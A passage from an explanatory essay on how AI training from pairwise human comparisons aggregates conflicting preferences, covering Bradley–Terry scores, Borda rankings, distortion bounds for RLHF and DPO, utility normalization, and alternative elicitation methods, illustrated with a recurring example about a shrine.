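| Sigmoid | 0.83 | 0.50 | Accepted |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.2 | 6.2 | Rejected |

An engineer who chose the sigmoid because it stabilized training would also have decided that two mild preferences outweigh a sacred value.

### Pooling people who disagree

When developers pool everyone's comparisons, disagreement keeps the gaps between scores finite even without smoothing. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on each answer's score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

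In the original choice about the shrine, Ana and Ben rank Build first and Preserve last, and Chloe does the reverse. If all three choose consistently, each pair of options is decided by two votes to one. Build wins two thirds of its comparisons, Mixed half and Preserve a third. Build's fitted score is about 0.47 above Mixed's, which is about 0.47 above Preserve's. A model trained on these scores would recommend clearing the shrine, although Mixed won under range normalization. Ana's near-indifference between Mixed and Build no longer affects the result, and Chloe's refusal to trade counts as one vote in three.

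Many developers replace conflicting answers with the majority's choice before training. Build then beats Mixed every time, so the best-fitting gap between them is infinite again, this time in favour of Build, which one person in three finds unacceptable.

### Guarantees for utilities between 0 and 1

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility people can lose when an AI learns only from comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may end up with half the average utility that was possible.

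They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each utility difference multiplied by a number β. They use the same β for everyone, which settles how to compare one person's utility with another's. If someone has a 1% chance of picking the worst option over the best, β is about 4.6. Even Chloe must then have at least a 1% chance of choosing the warm house over the shrine.

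With that β, the best possible guarantee is a distortion of about 2.34, which Nash learning achieves. The number comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. For tiny differences in utility, the chance of choosing the better option rises at a rate of 1.15 per point of utility. A full-point difference raises that chance from 50% to 99%, an average rate of only 0.49 per point. Comparisons therefore understate strong preferences relative to weak ones by up to the ratio of these rates, about 2.34.

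A case based on their proof shows how this happens. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In comparisons, the first answer wins about half the time, so it looks no better than the rest. But its average utility is 0.19, while each other answer's is 0.08.

The guarantee depends on the upper limit. If the 19% valued their favourite answer at 1,000, they would choose it every time instead of 99% of the time, which would barely change the data. That answer's average utility would be about 190, more than 2,000 times that of any other answer. In general, if utilities can run from 0 to R, the best guarantee is roughly βR/2 when R is large, so no finite guarantee covers people whose utility has no limit.

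Standard methods do worse even with the limit. Gölz and his co-authors prove that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback is strictly worse than the best guarantee, but they show only that it is at most the square of that guarantee, or about 5.5 here. When training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

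Aziz lists other reasons for assuming normalized utilities besides equal say and protection against inflated numbers. Normalization removes the effect of arbitrary units and focuses the analysis on how much of their own best outcome people get. In some settings, the scores can also represent how likely a person is to like something. Aziz admits that another reason is partly self-serving. Researchers use normalization as a "trick of the trade" because there is "little hope" of proving good guarantees when utilities are unbounded.

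Aziz then offers a justification that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. A distortion of 2.34 implies that an outcome achieves at least 43% of the highest possible total utility. No alternative can then give everyone at least 2.34 times as much utility and someone more than that, because its total would exceed the maximum. Multiplying Ben's utilities by a million doesn't change this, because the test compares each person's utility only with their own utility under the alternative.

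The guarantee is weak, however. Giving Ben all 1,000 units and Ana none passes the test, because no alternative could give Ben 2,340 units. The argument also assumes a highest possible total. If the AI could increase Ben's utility without limit, there would be no maximum, so no outcome could achieve 43% or any other fixed fraction of it.

Applied work also uses normalization. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how people weigh goals such as survival after surgery and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For an individual, the researchers treat making the weights add up to 1 as equivalent to making their squares add up to 1, since both represent the same preferences.

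The two conventions give different results when people's preferences are added together. A person who cares equally about four goals has a weight of 0.25 on each if the weights must sum to 1, and 0.5 on each if their squares must sum to 1. A person who cares about only one goal has a weight of 1 on it either way. Switching from sums to squares therefore doubles the influence of the person with four goals relative to the person with one.

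### Asking for more than a choice

Some researchers collect information about how strong preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes methods in which people label the strength of each preference or place it on a slider from −1 to 1. The slider's fixed ends cap the strength people can report, so Chloe has to rate a warm house either as highly as the shrine or close to 0. People who push the slider to the end for every question also gain more influence than those who save the ends for what matters most.

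*ResponseRank* infers the strength of a preference from signals people give without being asked, such as how long they take to choose. Halpern and colleagues say this time can carry information about intensity. But Ana might pick the blue door as quickly as Chloe picks the shrine, and then their response times wouldn't show any difference in intensity.

Asking the same person more than once can also help. If each person makes only one comparison, a town where nobody cares which option wins produces the same even split as a town divided into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these towns apart, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves, without such assumptions, that anonymous binary choices reveal only the overall balance of preference and that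 repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement persists.

Forced choices can also hide a conflict within one person. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) contrast choosing whether to save one's mother or 1,000 strangers with choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Someone might answer the first at random out of anguish and the second at random out of indifference, and the Bradley–Terry model would assign a gap of zero in both cases. A person who holds both the shrine and a nearby spring sacred could therefore seem to care about neither, even though the model would assign an infinite gap between either one and a new kitchen.

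Flanigan and Si find in simulations that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. They also note that comparisons of single cases can entirely miss priorities that concern a whole policy, such as not harming one group more than another. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly finds that binary comparisons fail to capture conditions that people express in words, including things an AI "should never" do.

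Flanigan and Si would ask people to state their priorities directly and use those priorities to interpret people's choices. Chloe could then say that the shrine comes first, and developers wouldn't have to guess this from ten identical answers. But Flanigan and Si's model describes one person at a time, so it doesn't determine how to weigh her priority against Ana's and Ben's.
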